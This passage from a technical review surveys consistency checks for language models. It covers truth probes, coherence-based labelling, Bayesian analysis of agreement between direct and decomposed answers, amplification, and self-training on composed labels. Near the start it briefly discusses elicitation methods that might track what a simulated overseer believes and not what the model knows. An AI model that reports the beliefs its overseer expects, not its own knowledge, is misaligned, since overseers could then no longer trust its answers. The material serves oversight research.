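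The negation check may have contributed little even when CCS succeeded. One of the other two methods takes the difference between the activations for "Yes" and "No" and finds the direction in which it varies most, with no penalty for inconsistency. Farquhar and colleagues found that this method and CCS make similar predictions, and they cite an earlier calculation by Emmons that it is 97% to 98% as effective as CCS in the original paper's experiments. These results are evidence against CCS, but weaker evidence about consistency checks that have a larger effect on what a model learns.

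Decomposition checks are stricter than negation checks because they connect different questions. Suppose a decomposer asks separately whether each of two reviews is positive, then combines the answers with "and". A probe that had learned to detect "Banana" at the end of a question would probably fail, since the word at the end of the combined question is unrelated to the words at the ends of the other two. A probe that consistently tracks Alice's opinions could pass, because if she thinks each review is positive, she presumably also thinks that "both are positive" is true. Farquhar and colleagues likewise expect more sophisticated methods to have trouble separating what a model knows from what a character it simulates would believe. In the case of the human simulator, that character is the overseer.

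### Labels that predict one another

*Internal coherence maximisation*, which Jiaxin Wen and colleagues introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), connects the questions in another way. It searches for a set of labels, such as "true" and "false", that maximises

U = α P − I

P measures how well the language model predicts each label from all the other labelled examples, I counts logical contradictions between labels, and α sets the balance between the two. Labels score well on P if they share a pattern that the model can use to predict them.

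Labels would be easy to predict if every example had the same one, but counting contradictions helps rule this out. When comparing two replies, for instance, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" can't both be true. But a labelling that reverses every comparison is as free of contradictions as the correct one, so the method has to rely on what the model already associates with words like "true" and "better" to prefer the correct labelling.

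This often worked. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the labels the search produced. These models matched ones fine-tuned on correct labels in tests of common misconceptions and of checking solutions to school maths problems. They did better than models trained on crowd workers' labels at judging which reply to a user is more helpful and harmless.

The researchers tested the method on an invented user who likes poems that mention the sun, and it did no better than chance at finding that user's choices. Labels based on this preference would have been perfectly consistent, but the preference was not salient to the model, which had no reason to expect it. The method is also impractical for long texts because it needs to fit many labelled examples into the model's input at once.

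The successes and the failure fit the results for CCS. Truth and helpfulness are prominent concepts for a model trained on human writing, so a search for a coherent pattern can find them on familiar questions. On a dataset where every example included Alice's opinion, labels that copied her opinion would also be easy to predict and free of contradictions. It is hard to test whether truth is still the most prominent pattern on questions that people can't answer, because nobody has the correct labels.

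### Fairy tales and independent witnesses

Philosophers have raised a similar problem for *coherentism*, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. A standard objection is that incompatible systems of belief can be equally coherent. Moritz Schlick argued in 1934 that anyone who takes coherence as the criterion of truth must accept a fairy tale with no contradictions as readily as a history book.

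Laurence BonJour, who defended coherentism in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), answered that a system of beliefs about the world must also keep taking in observations. A fairy tale would not stay coherent for long if its author had to add whatever people saw each day. In a decomposition tree, leaf answers that someone has checked serve as the observations.

A more coherent set of beliefs is not necessarily more likely to be true. In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann considered witnesses who report independently and are equally reliable. They proved that no coherence ranking that covers every set of reports can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets is more probable, even when the witnesses' reliability and the initial probability of the whole set are held fixed.

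Two invented stories show the difficulty. Each consists of three claims and has an initial probability of 10% of being entirely true. They differ in how they are likely to be false:

| | Story 1 | Story 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one claim false | 20% | 10% |
| Exactly two claims false | 0% | 50% |
| All three claims false | 70% | 30% |
| Probability after reports from good witnesses | 83% | 87% |
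| Probability after reports from poor witnesses | 35% | 32% |

A different witness reports each claim. Good witnesses are ten times as likely to report a claim if it is true as if it is false, and poor witnesses only twice as likely. Story 2 is more probable if the witnesses are good, but story 1 is more probable if they are poor. A coherence measure that depends only on how the claims fit together would rank the stories the same way in both cases.

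Erik Olsson reached a similar negative result in *Against Coherence* (2005). He also stressed that agreement supports a claim only if the witnesses are to some extent independent and each has some credibility alone. Suppose a yes-or-no claim starts with a 50% probability of being true, and two independent witnesses who are each right 70% of the time both say yes. The probability rises to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%. If each is right only half the time, their agreement leaves the probability at 50%. If the first is right 70% of the time and the second only repeats the first, the probability is 70%, the same as with one witness.

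The direct and decomposed answers to a question come from the same model, so they are not fully independent and may contain a *shared error*, a mistake that appears in both. Distillation makes them even less independent.

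## Agreement as an error detector in language models

How much agreement is worth depends on how often the two routes share a mistake. Suppose a model's direct answers are right on 60 out of 100 questions. Its decomposed answer matches the direct one on 90% of the questions it gets right and on 10% of those it gets wrong. The two then agree on 54 right answers and 4 wrong ones, so by Bayes' rule

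P(correct | agree) = (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.54/0.58 ≈ 0.93

Agreement raises the probability of a correct answer from 60% to 93%. Disagreement occurs on 42 questions, and the direct answer is wrong on 36 of them.

If shared errors raise the agreement rate on wrong answers from 10% to 60%, the two routes still agree on 54 right answers but also on 24 wrong ones. The probability that an agreed answer is right is then 54/78, or about 69%.

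The odds of a correct answer start at 60 to 40, or 1.5, and agreement multiplies them by the agreement rate for right answers divided by the rate for wrong ones. That ratio is 9 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. If right and wrong answers agree equally often, the ratio is 1 and agreement is no evidence that an answer is correct, however common it is. This happens when a model has been trained to a fixed point, where both rates are 100%.

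You can't work out the ratio from the overall agreement rate alone. In the second example, the two routes agree on 78% of questions. A model that is right 85% of the time and has the agreement rates of the first example also reaches 78%, but when its answers agree, they are 98% likely to be correct. Telling the two models apart requires questions with known answers.

### Earlier checks

Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022), in *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, studied what subanswers indicate about the main answer. They gave two small language models questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, then asked them the subquestions. T5, the better model, answered 85% of the subquestions correctly when it got the main question right and 64% when it got the main question wrong, although it got only 59 main questions wrong.

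Fifty people then guessed whether T5 had answered correctly, on a set of questions where it was right half the time. People who saw only the question and T5's answer guessed correctly 58% of the time. Adding the subquestions and subanswers raised this to 63.5%. Adding the subquestions alone didn't help, and people who saw the subanswers but not the main answer were correct only 53% of the time. This suggests that the gain, though modest, came from comparing the main answer with the subanswers.

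Yang, Yan and Agrawal (2024), in *Decompose and Compare Consistency*, automated the comparison for models that answer questions about images. One model wrote the subquestions and the model under test answered them. Then either the model under test or a separate language model, which couldn't see the image, combined the subanswers. If the combined answer matched the direct answer, the method classified the direct answer as reliable.

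The rate of wrong verdicts depended on which model combined the subanswers. LLaVA, the weakest of the three models tested, produced 36.7% wrong verdicts on average when it combined its own subanswers, and 32.4% when a separate model combined them. In one example from the appendix, the model under test correctly identified some birds as geese in a subanswer, then repeated its original wrong answer. The separate model used the subanswer and reached a different conclusion. InternVL, the strongest model, did better when it combined its own subanswers, with 26.8% wrong verdicts compared with 33.8% for the separate model. A separate combiner removes one source of shared error, but the subanswers still come from the model under test.

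In its best setting for each model, the method gave fewer wrong verdicts than the best alternative, by 0.8 to 5.1 percentage points. For InternVL, its verdicts were wrong 26.8% of the time, compared with 32.1% for trusting every answer, so the method is useful but far from a reliable filter.

### Three calls to the model

Bottman and colleagues test two-step questions with a check they call *operadic consistency*. (An *operad* is a mathematical structure that describes how operations plug into one another, as the answer to one subquestion plugs into the next.) They call the model once for the original question and once for each subquestion, then score how well the direct and decomposed answers agree. They instruct the model to reply in a few words without explaining its reasoning, and they switch off random sampling so that each call gives the model's most likely reply.

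The experiment used twelve models, ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, and 2,052 questions from four datasets. The models had to answer HotpotQA and StrategyQA questions from memory, while MuSiQue and DROP questions came with a passage to read. StrategyQA answers are yes or no, and most DROP answers are numbers.

The main alternative was self-consistency. The researchers had each model write out its reasoning ten times, with random variation, and measured how well the ten final answers agreed. The first two rows of the table show how closely a model's average score tracks its accuracy across the twelve models, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The other rows show how well each score alone predicts whether a particular answer is correct, measured by pseudo-R², where 0 means the score is no help.

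| | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | StrategyQA | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across models: operadic consistency | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Across models: self-consistency | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Single answers: operadic consistency | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Single answers: self-consistency | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Single answers: semantic entropy | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Operadic consistency was the only method with a correlation of at least 0.85 on all four datasets, so it can rank models without an answer key. When Bottman and colleagues fitted a line to eleven models and used it to predict the twelfth model's accuracy from its agreement rate, the prediction was off by 3.0 percentage points on average. The same procedure with self-consistency was off by 4.6 points and needed more than three times as many calls. The largest error with operadic consistency was 13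 points, on DROP.

The DROP result also depends on what counts as the same answer. The correlation is 0.86 when Bottman and colleagues treat "five" and "5" as equal, but 0.37 under the dataset's standard scoring, which treats them as different and so partly measures how a model formats its answers. When another language model judged whether answers matched, the correlations on the four datasets ranged from 0.69 to 0.97.

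### Ranking models and checking answers

Agreement can correlate strongly with accuracy across models and still fail to pick out a model's mistakes. Suppose a weak model is right 40% of the time and its two routes agree on half of all questions, while a stronger model is right 80% of the time and its routes agree on 90%. Within each model, the routes agree equally often whether the answer is right or wrong. Ranking the two models by agreement would rank them correctly by accuracy, but agreement wouldn't help identify which of either model's answers are wrong.

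The DROP column shows a milder version of this. Operadic consistency has a correlation of 0.86 across models, but it predicts single answers less well than semantic entropy does. Self-consistency on MuSiQue shows the opposite pattern, since it ranks the models poorly but still carries some information about single answers.

Bottman and colleagues tested whether each score adds information to the others by fitting a regression for each dataset, with operadic consistency, self-consistency and semantic entropy as predictors of a correct answer. All three contributed to the prediction on every dataset. Full agreement between the direct and decomposed answers multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 9 on MuSiQue and about 3 on DROP, compared with full disagreement and with the other two scores held fixed.

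These regressions pool the answers of all twelve models without adjusting for their overall accuracy, so part of the effect could come from strong models agreeing more often, as in the imaginary pair above. Better evidence comes from a test in which the researchers fitted a combined score on eleven models and used it to rank the answers of the twelfth. They measured the ranking by its *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

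Adding operadic consistency to three-sample self-consistency raised the AUROC by 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the dataset. Accuracy on a model's highest-ranked questions rose by about 9 percentage points, averaged over every possible cut-off. Each ranking covers a single model's answers, so differences between models can't produce these gains.

The paper calls this an equal-cost comparison because each method needs three calls. But the combined score needs both sets of calls, six in total, which is twice as many as self-consistency alone. Gains over self-consistency with ten samples were smaller but still positive on every dataset.

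Self-consistency may also have looked weak because it measured how well ten reasoned answers agreed with one another, while the answer under test was the one the model gave without writing out any reasoning. If a model answers "Eleanor Roosevelt" without reasoning but "Bess Truman" all ten times with reasoning, self-consistency is perfect even though the answer under test is wrong. None of the alternatives in the paper compares the unreasoned answer with a reasoned one. Such a comparison might catch many of the same errors without a decomposer.

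Bottman and colleagues tested an alternative explanation, that operadic consistency only measures how unstable the decomposed answer is. They kept the first subanswer fixed and sampled the second step ten times. Agreement among those ten answers added no useful evidence of correctness, while operadic consistency remained a strong predictor.

### One false alarm and one wrong agreement

The paper's appendix includes questions where the check misleads, all answered by Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. One asks which mythology the birthplace of Eutychides, an ancient sculptor, belongs to. The model's direct answer, "Greek mythology", is correct. In the decomposed version, it correctly names the city as Sicyon, but the second subquestion is "What is Sicyon a part of?" and the model answers "Corinthia", the region. The check raises a false alarm because the person who wrote the subquestion left out the word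 "mythology", which shows that even human-written decompositions are not always valid.

Another question asks what place gets the most rain in the state where Sandy High School is. The model correctly identifies the state as Oregon and answers "Coastal mountains" by both routes. The reference answer is "the Coast Range", so this is scored as agreement on a wrong answer. A more lenient marker might accept it, since the Coast Range is a coastal mountain chain. This makes it a milder case than a model naming the wrong president and then correctly naming his wife.

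### Models that reason before answering

Bottman and colleagues also tested five models that write out a chain of reasoning before every answer, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2.6. They used up to 100 questions per model from each of four datasets, with GSM8K (school maths problems) replacing HotpotQA. They had another language model extract two subquestions from the reasoning instead of using human-written ones, and left out questions where it found no clear split, typically 5% to 15%.

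One question asks who the female star of *Gone with the Wind* was married to. The model Cogito v2.1 answered directly with Clark Gable, her co-star. In its reasoning, it correctly answered the subquestion of who the star was (Vivien Leigh), but then muddled the names of her two husbands. The muddled answer was not much use on its own, but its mismatch with the direct answer correctly cast doubt on Clark Gable.

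Self-consistency was the stronger single signal for these models, with a pseudo-R² of 0.174 from three samples, against 0.128 for operadic consistency. Combining the two raised the pseudo-R² to 0.226, so operadic consistency added some information beyond self-consistency. When the researchers analysed each dataset separately, they found no statistically detectable gain from it on DROP.

Adding operadic consistency to three samples raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.13, but again required extra calls. With ten samples the gains were 0.01 to 0.05, and on StrategyQA and DROP they were small enough to be due to chance.

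One likely reason for the change is that the direct answers and the samples now come from the same process, written-out reasoning, so the samples show how stable the answer under test is. A second reason may be that the two routes are less independent. According to the appendix, the first subanswer comes from the model's original reasoning, and the model answers only the second subquestion afresh. If the original reasoning names the wrong film star, both routes start from the same mistake.

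### Abstaining when the answers differ

An agreement check can also determine when a model should say "I don't know". *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this use on nine models, without documents or search tools, using 1,433 questions from six datasets. Some questions had more than two steps. For example, to answer which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital, the model lists the founding members, then their capitals, then picks the northernmost.

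Each model answered every question in three ways. In the *direct* version, it saw only the question. In the *assistive* version, it received the whole list of subquestions and answered them in a single reply. In the *incremental* version, it answered each subquestion in a separate call, without seeing the original question or the other steps, and a final call combined the results. The model abstained if Gemini 2.5 Flash judged that its direct answer differed in meaning from the decomposed one.

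Decomposition made the smaller models much more accurate. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B went from 32% to 59% on the Bamboogle dataset when it received the subquestions. The strongest models gained little, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 lost 8 points on MuSiQue with the incremental method. Disagreement still helped identify their errors.

The researchers compared abstaining when answers disagreed with asking the model "Are you sure?" and abstaining if the answer was no. They scored both methods by F1, which combines the share of abstentions that were justified with the share of wrong answers caught. Across three main models and six datasets, disagreement had the higher F1 in seventeen of eighteen comparisons, mainly because it caught more errors. On Bamboogle, asking Llama-3.3-70B if it was sure caught 37% of its wrong answers, while the assistive comparison caught 90%.

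F1 can make a method look better than it is when a model is usually wrong. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, had an F1 of 0.91 on MuSiQue with the assistive comparison. But its direct answers there were wrong 88% of the time, so abstaining on every question would have scored 0.94. AUROC doesn't reward abstaining on everything, and by that measure disagreement scored 0.65 and "Are you sure?" scored 0.64.

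Repeated sampling again did better on a stronger model. Madhwal and colleagues collected seven direct answers to each question and counted how many supported the most common one. Averaged over three datasets, this count gave an AUROC of 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, slightly above the 0.73 for the assistive comparison. For Llama-3.3-70B, the comparison scored much higher, 0.81 to 0.65. The assistive comparison used about 5.6 times as many tokens (units of text) as a direct answer, and sampling used about 6.5 times.

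A mismatch is a reason to doubt the direct answer, but not necessarily to prefer the decomposed one. When GPT-5.1's direct and assistive answers differed, both were wrong in 67% of cases, only the direct answer was right in 18%, and only the assistive answer was right in 15%. Switching to the assistive answer whenever the two differed would therefore have made GPT-5.1 slightly less accurate, whereas abstaining would have removed far more wrong answers than right ones.

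### Wrong answers that agree

GPT-5.1 did worst relative to "Are you sure?" on CRAG, a dataset from which the researchers took 163 multi-step factual questions. The assistive comparison caught 40% of its wrong answers and the incremental one caught 37%. So the two routes gave the same answer for about 60% of its errors, the same rate as in the second example at the start of this section. They also agreed on more than 90% of its right answers. By Bayes' rule, agreement raised the probability of a correct answer from 65% to only about 74%.

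Llama-3.3-70B's results on Bamboogle are close to the first example. About 93% of its right answers agreed, compared with about 10% of its wrong ones. Agreement raised the probability of a correct answer from 46% to about 88%.

Madhwal and colleagues use a *reliability multiplier* to summarise how informative agreement is. They divide the number of correct answers on which a model's two routes agree by the number of correct answers on which the routes disagree. This leaves out wrong answers, so it doesn't measure how often the routes agree on those. A model whose two routes always agreed would have an infinite multiplier, even if half its answers were wrong.

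The table shows the missing rate for GPT-5.1 and the assistive comparison. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy, agreement and error-detection scores, so they are approximate.

| | Direct answers correct | Reliability multiplier | Wrong answers that agree | Correct when both agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 85% | 20 | 37% | 94% |
| Mintaka | 86% | 42 | 68% | 90% |
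| HotpotQA | 74% | 9 | 36% | 88% |
| FRAMES | 72% | 10 | 48% | 83% |
| CRAG | 65% | 12 | 60% | 74% |
| MuSiQue | 54% | 5 | 41% | 71% |

Mintaka has the highest multiplier in the study, 50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and also the highest share of wrong answers on which the two routes agree. The routes agreed on about 70% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's wrong answers. GPT-5.1 got 41 of Mintaka's 298 questions wrong, and the routes agreed on about 28 of these. For GPT-5.1, agreement raises the odds of a correct answer by a factor of only about 1.4, the smallest improvement in the table.

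The same calculation for other models suggests that wrong answers agree more often as models improve. Depending on the dataset, 8–17% of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers agreed, compared with 10–34% of Llama-3.3-70B's and 36–68% of GPT-5.1's. Part of the difference is that stronger models answer more consistently, whether they are right or wrong. Qwen3-8B was erratic even when it was right, and on MuSiQue only about 39% of its correct direct answers matched the assistive ones.

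Mistakes in the answer keys could also contribute. If a reference answer is wrong and a model gives the true answer by both routes, the scoring counts a shared error. A strong model makes few real mistakes, so these cases make up a larger share of its apparent errors. If 2% of Mintaka's reference answers were wrong, they could account for about six of the 28. The trend is large enough that it is probably real, but the exact percentages are less certain.

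Asking "Are you sure?" helped detect some of the stable errors. For GPT-5.1 on CRAG, it had an AUROC of 0.74, against 0.67 for the assistive comparison. Abstaining when either method flagged an answer gave an AUROC of 0.81. The question apparently elicited doubt about some answers even though the model had given them twice.

GPT-5.1 dates from 2025, and Bottman and colleagues left out the largest commercial systems, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Therefore, neither study shows whether the share of wrong answers that agree keeps rising in stronger models. If it does, agreement will become more common and less informative.

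### Decompositions that people had checked

In both studies, most of the decompositions came from people or had passed a human check. Bottman and colleagues took theirs from annotated datasets, except for the five reasoning models. Madhwal and colleagues had a language model write or convert theirs, then checked every one by hand. They removed 55 of their 1,488 questions because the question was ambiguous, the answer could change over time, or the decomposition didn't lead to the answer. Checking the decompositions lets them attribute disagreement to the model's knowledge or execution. It also means their results measure how well a model carries out a sound plan, and don't test the decomposer.

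Madhwal and colleagues examined model-written decompositions separately. Qwen2.5-72B wrote 120, of which 103 (86%) were valid on inspection. They did not repeat the abstention experiment with these, but the figures for GPT-5.1 on CRAG allow a rough estimate of how invalid decompositions would affect the results. With checked decompositions, about 78% of disagreements came from a wrong direct answer. If 14% of decompositions were invalid, spread evenly over the questions, and always produced a mismatch, that share would fall to about 57%, because many more correct answers would be wrongly flagged.

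An invalid decomposition can also produce agreement. In the question about Kansas, a model might equate the First Lady with the president's wife in its direct answer too, and the decomposition would then lead to the same wrong answer. Removing questions with faulty decompositions removes such cases, so the measured rates of shared error exclude mistakes that the decomposer and the model both make.

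## Training models on composed answers

Unlike the studies of error detection, which left the models unchanged, this approach trains a model on its own decomposed answers. Suppose those answers are wrong on 9% of questions, and the trained model gives a different answer on 2% of questions. The model's error rate must then be between 7% and 11%, because wherever the two answers match, they are either both right or both wrong. Shin and colleagues prove that, in general, the two error rates can't differ by more than the rate of disagreement. If the model learns to reproduce the decomposed answers perfectly, it will be exactly as accurate as they are.

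Training a model on composed answers is therefore worthwhile only where those answers are better than the model's own. The first experiments were set up to meet this condition, and later ones examined what happens when it isn't met.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five puzzles. In each one, the model received a *context*, such as a random network of 64 points, and answered questions about it. A short program took the place of the human decomposer.

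| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an element end up after up to 63 shuffles? | Ask about half the shuffles, twice | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of this variable? | Look up its definition, then ask for the two variables in it | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to this point's tree? | Ask for a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
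| Wildcard search | What do all entries matching a pattern add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one point to another? | Ask for the first step, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |

To find where an element is after 13 identical shuffles, for example, the program asks where it is after six, then where an element in that position goes after six more. The program looks up the last shuffle itself.

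If a person did the splitting, millions of decompositions would be far too expensive, so the training loop was designed to need few of them. Four processes ran in parallel:

1. The program answered some questions with the model's help, and the researchers recorded each subquestion and each final answer.
2. A second neural network learned to imitate the program from these records.
3. This imitator took over the program's role and, again with the model's help, answered many more questions.
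4. The model learned to give the resulting answers directly.

The program supplied between 6,000 and 24,000 decompositions per task, while ordinary supervised training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. The difference makes sense, since learning to halve a problem is much easier than learning to solve it.

Training started with small puzzles and moved to larger ones whenever the model correctly predicted at least 85% of the amplified answers in its dataset. This threshold measured agreement with the decomposer, regardless of whether the answers were correct. The program returned a question mark whenever the subanswers were inconsistent or inconclusive. Christiano and colleagues excluded question marks from the count because they are easy to predict, and a model could otherwise have met the threshold early in training by predicting that the decomposer would fail.

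The shortest-path task contains a loop of the kind that can break the guarantee of correctness. To find the first step of a route, the program queries the model for the first step of the same route. It then gets a second candidate, either by querying again or by picking a random neighbouring point, and keeps whichever is closer to the destination by the model's estimate. The random neighbours probably explain why the loop did no harm. They add candidates that didn't come from the model, and the program can look up whether two points are connected.

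The amplified models solved all five tasks and needed at most modestly more training steps than supervised training. Generating the target answers also roughly doubled the computation per question. Christiano and colleagues considered this a success, since amplification is meant for tasks where supervised training isn't possible.

The compositions in these tasks were valid and the program could look up basic facts, so a perfect learner was bound to succeed. The experiments showed that a real neural network could also succeed, even though its targets kept changing and came partly from an imitation of the decomposer. The researchers also chose the training questions so that every subquestion would come up reasonably often. The designer would have to do the same for questions about transit systems, without knowing in advance which subquestions people would ask.

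### Composed labels against direct labels

Shin and colleagues removed some of these supports in a method they call *compositional self-improvement*. A model first learns small problems from correct answers. In each later round, the researchers give it larger problems, each with a decomposition. The model from the previous round answers the components, and a fixed rule (or, in one task, the model itself) combines these answers into a label. An optional filter discards some labels without using the correct answers to the larger problems. The model then trains on the remaining labels, mixed with practice on small problems.

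The maze, block-addition and longest-run tasks described earlier used small networks of 14.2 million parameters that read text one character at a time. The mazes grew from one room to 13 over twelve rounds. Over eight rounds, the additions grew from at most seven digits to 23, and the longest-run strings grew from at most ten digits to 83. In a fourth task, Qwen3.5-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, wrote Bash pipelines, which are chains of short text-processing commands.

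For comparison, the researchers ran *direct self-improvement*, where the model answers each large problem in one step and trains on its own answer. The starting model, problems and schedule were the same, so only the source of the labels differed. The table gives accuracy on problems larger than those the model first learned.

| Task | Before | After direct labels | After composed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
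| Mazes of 2–13 rooms | 0% | 0% | 80.9% |
| Sums of 8–23 digits, filtered | 0% | 0% | 93.7% |
| Longest run, 11–83 digits, filtered | 59.8% | 75.9% | 97.6% |
| Pipelines of 2–6 commands | 5.2% | at most 11% at any length | 88.1% |

Direct labels helped only on the longest-run task, where the starting model could already solve many of the longer strings. A model trained on its own wrong answers learns to repeat them. Composed labels can include answers the model would never have given in one step.

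The comparison might be unfair to direct labels if the problems grew too quickly. An earlier method, by Nayoung Lee and colleagues, lengthens addition problems by one digit at a time and discards suspiciously short answers. Shin and colleagues tried it with models that could already add eight-digit numbers. It reached nine digits in the first round and got no further in 16 rounds. The length filter couldn't catch wrong answers that had the right number of digits.

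### When the components are weak

Shin and colleagues tested how much the starting model matters by stopping its initial training on single-room mazes at different points, then running the same 12 rounds from each one. A model that began with 79.9% accuracy on single rooms ended with 19.4% accuracy on mazes of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that began with 99.4% ended with 80.9%.

The labels explain much of the difference:

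| Accuracy on one room at the start | Wrong labels, two rooms | Wrong labels, 13 rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 79.9% | 38.1% | 77.1% |
| 90.4% | 17.5% | 48.5% |
| 95.0% | 10.3% | 32.2% |
| 99.4% | 1.2% | 4.7% |

A route through a maze fails if it fails in any one room. The weakest of these models got 21.4% of the individual rooms in its first labels wrong. If its errors were independent, it would get both rooms right about 62% of the time (0.786²), and 38% of the labels would be wrong, which matches the measured rate.

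With 13 rooms, fewer labels were wrong than this calculation predicts. If errors are independent, a 77.1% rate of wrong labels implies an error rate of about 11% per room, roughly half the original rate. The model therefore seems to have improved at single rooms during training, but the growing number of rooms outweighed the gain.

In the main experiment, the final model solved only 47% of 13-room mazes, even though 93.8% of the 13-room labels were correct. It had trained on that size for a single round, and most of its errors occurred because it had not yet learned to reproduce its labels through distillation.

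### When the rule is wrong

The addition task tests the opposite problem, with reliable components and a rule that loses carries between blocks. Without the filter, the model improved at first and then got worse. At the end it correctly answered 33.5% of sums with 8 to 23 digits and 11% of the 23-digit ones. With the filter, it correctly answered 93.7% and 80%.

The errors came from the rule for combining the components, not from the components themselves. In the last round without the filter, 83.5% of the labels were wrong, and 83.3% of the sums had a carry across a boundary between blocks. The sums got longer as training continued, and longer sums have more boundaries where the rule can fail. Among the longest sums in each round, the share of correct labels fell from 38% in the first round to 3.2% in the last.

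It isn't clear whether the model learned the rule's wrong answers or just became unreliable. Shin and colleagues report the model's accuracy but don't compare its wrong answers with the rule's. The model can't have copied the rule perfectly. When the starting model answered each block of the test sums and the rule joined the results, only 23.2% of the joined answers were correct. The trained model got 33.5% right, so on at least a tenth of the sums it was right where the joined answer was wrong.

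One possible reason is that nothing shows the model where the blocks begin and end. Cutting 1160 + 2245 in the middle gives the wrong answer 33105, but cutting after the first digit gives 3 and 405, which join to make the correct 3405. If the cuts fall in different places in different examples, the labels for similar problems will follow different patterns, and the model may not learn any of them. A simple test would be to count how many of the model's wrong answers are impossibly large, as 33105 is for the sum of two four-digit numbers.

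The filtered model never trained on a sum with a carry across that sum's block boundaries, yet it can solve such sums. Shin and colleagues suggest that it learned to carry from examples inside the blocks and applied this at other positions. The model is right on 93.7% of the test sums, compared with 23.2% for the joined answers, so on at least 70% of the sums the direct answer is right and the joined one is wrong. Using the same rule to check the finished model would therefore flag most of its correct answers as wrong.

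The filter works only because the rule's failures are easy to recognise in addition, unlike those of the First Lady decomposition.

Where the rule was always valid, decomposing at test time usually worked better than training. The starting model solved 88.6% of mazes with two or more rooms when it answered room by room, compared with 80.9% for the trained model answering in one step. For Bash pipelines, the figures were 94.9% and 88.1%. The trained model, however, needs no decomposition or extra calls at test time.

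### When no label contains the answer

A model can also learn from labels that are almost all correct and still fail on a whole class of problems. In the longest-run task, the rule can't return a run longer than the ones it finds in each half of a string. The filter removes strings in which a run crosses the middle. This leaves hardly any wrong labels, but it also removes the long runs.

The model scored 97.6% on the ordinary test, which concealed the problem because only about 7% of random 83-digit strings contain a run of four or more. Shin and colleagues therefore built strings whose longest run crossed the middle and was longer than any run in either half. Accuracy fell steeply as the difference in length grew. When the crossing run was three digits longer, accuracy was close to zero, with or without the filter.

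The filter also removed boundary cases from the addition task, but the model still handled them. A carry at a boundary works like a carry inside a block, and the training data included many of those. By contrast, a run of nine identical digits requires the answer "nine", which may not have appeared in any label.

Shin and colleagues show why more training of the same kind doesn't help. For some sets of answers, such as all runs of up to six digits, the rule produces a composed answer in the set whenever every component's answer is in the set. A model that never answers outside such a set therefore loses no accuracy on the training examples. Even if one example in a thousand does need an answer outside the set, ignoring it lowers training accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. The model can agree with its decomposer on every training problem and still be wrong on every problem that needs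 a longer run.

### Command lines and chained questions

The Bash experiment shows the advantage of composed labels most clearly. In the first round, 91% of the composed labels were correct, compared with 8% of the direct ones. By the third round, with pipelines of four commands, 81% of the composed labels and 0.5% of the direct ones were correct. The starting model could write 118 of the 119 individual commands correctly, and a pipe joins correct commands into a correct pipeline.

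Part of this gap comes from the format of the answers and has little to do with reasoning. The starting model answered about 70% of multi-step instructions with a single command, as if the task called for only one. One round of training on two-command pipelines mostly fixed this. But later rounds did more than correct the format. Between the first and third rounds, accuracy on six-command pipelines rose by 21 percentage points, although training never included pipelines that long.

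Coverage mattered here as well. The researchers kept 30 commands out of the training pipelines but let the model practise them individually. Accuracy on pipelines of two to six commands was 88% when all the commands had appeared in training pipelines, 73% when one had not, and 46% when none had. The model could still write the excluded commands correctly on their own, so its difficulty was in combining them.

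The gains were smaller for chained factual questions from MuSiQue. Three sizes of Qwen3.5 answered questions with two to four steps, using passages supplied with each. The first two results columns give the accuracy of the first round's labels, and the last two give accuracy on two-step questions answered directly.

| Model | Direct labels correct | Composed labels correct | Model before training | Model after composed labels |
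|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 28.9% | 44.8% | 22.4% | 33.8% |
| 4B | 44.5% | 60.5% | 34.0% | 50.5% |
| 9B | 53.2% | 65.2% | 43.1% | 59.2% |

Most mistakes came at the last step, where the model answers the original question with its earlier answers in view, even though the annotated decompositions supported the right answer. In the first round, the 2B model got 13% of the first steps wrong and 58% of the last ones. At every model size, more than 80% of the wrong labels had a correct first answer.

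Shin and colleagues also compared labels with subanswers after training, in an appendix on the sources of label errors. For mazes and Bash pipelines, where the rules are valid, every wrong label had at least one wrong subanswer, and a wrong subanswer almost always made the label wrong.

Errors in intermediate steps led to wrong labels much less often on MuSiQue. In the last round, 70.5% of the 9B model's labels for four-step questions were correct, but about half of these correct labels followed at least one intermediate answer that differed from the reference. Some of the differences are only in wording, because the researchers scored the steps more strictly than the labels. In other cases the model probably corrected an earlier error at the last step, where it could still read the passages and the original question. A correct label is therefore weak evidence that the steps behind it were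 correct.

### Rewards for agreement among samples

Training on composed answers is a form of imitation, but agreement can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. In the best-known reward of this kind, the *majority-vote reward*, the model answers the same question several times, and every answer that matches the most common one earns a point. This signal is related to decomposition consistency but differs from it because it involves no subquestions.

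In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) state the proposition that if training maximises this reward, the probability of the answer the model initially favours rises to 1. If that answer is wrong, such training makes the model certain of it anyway.

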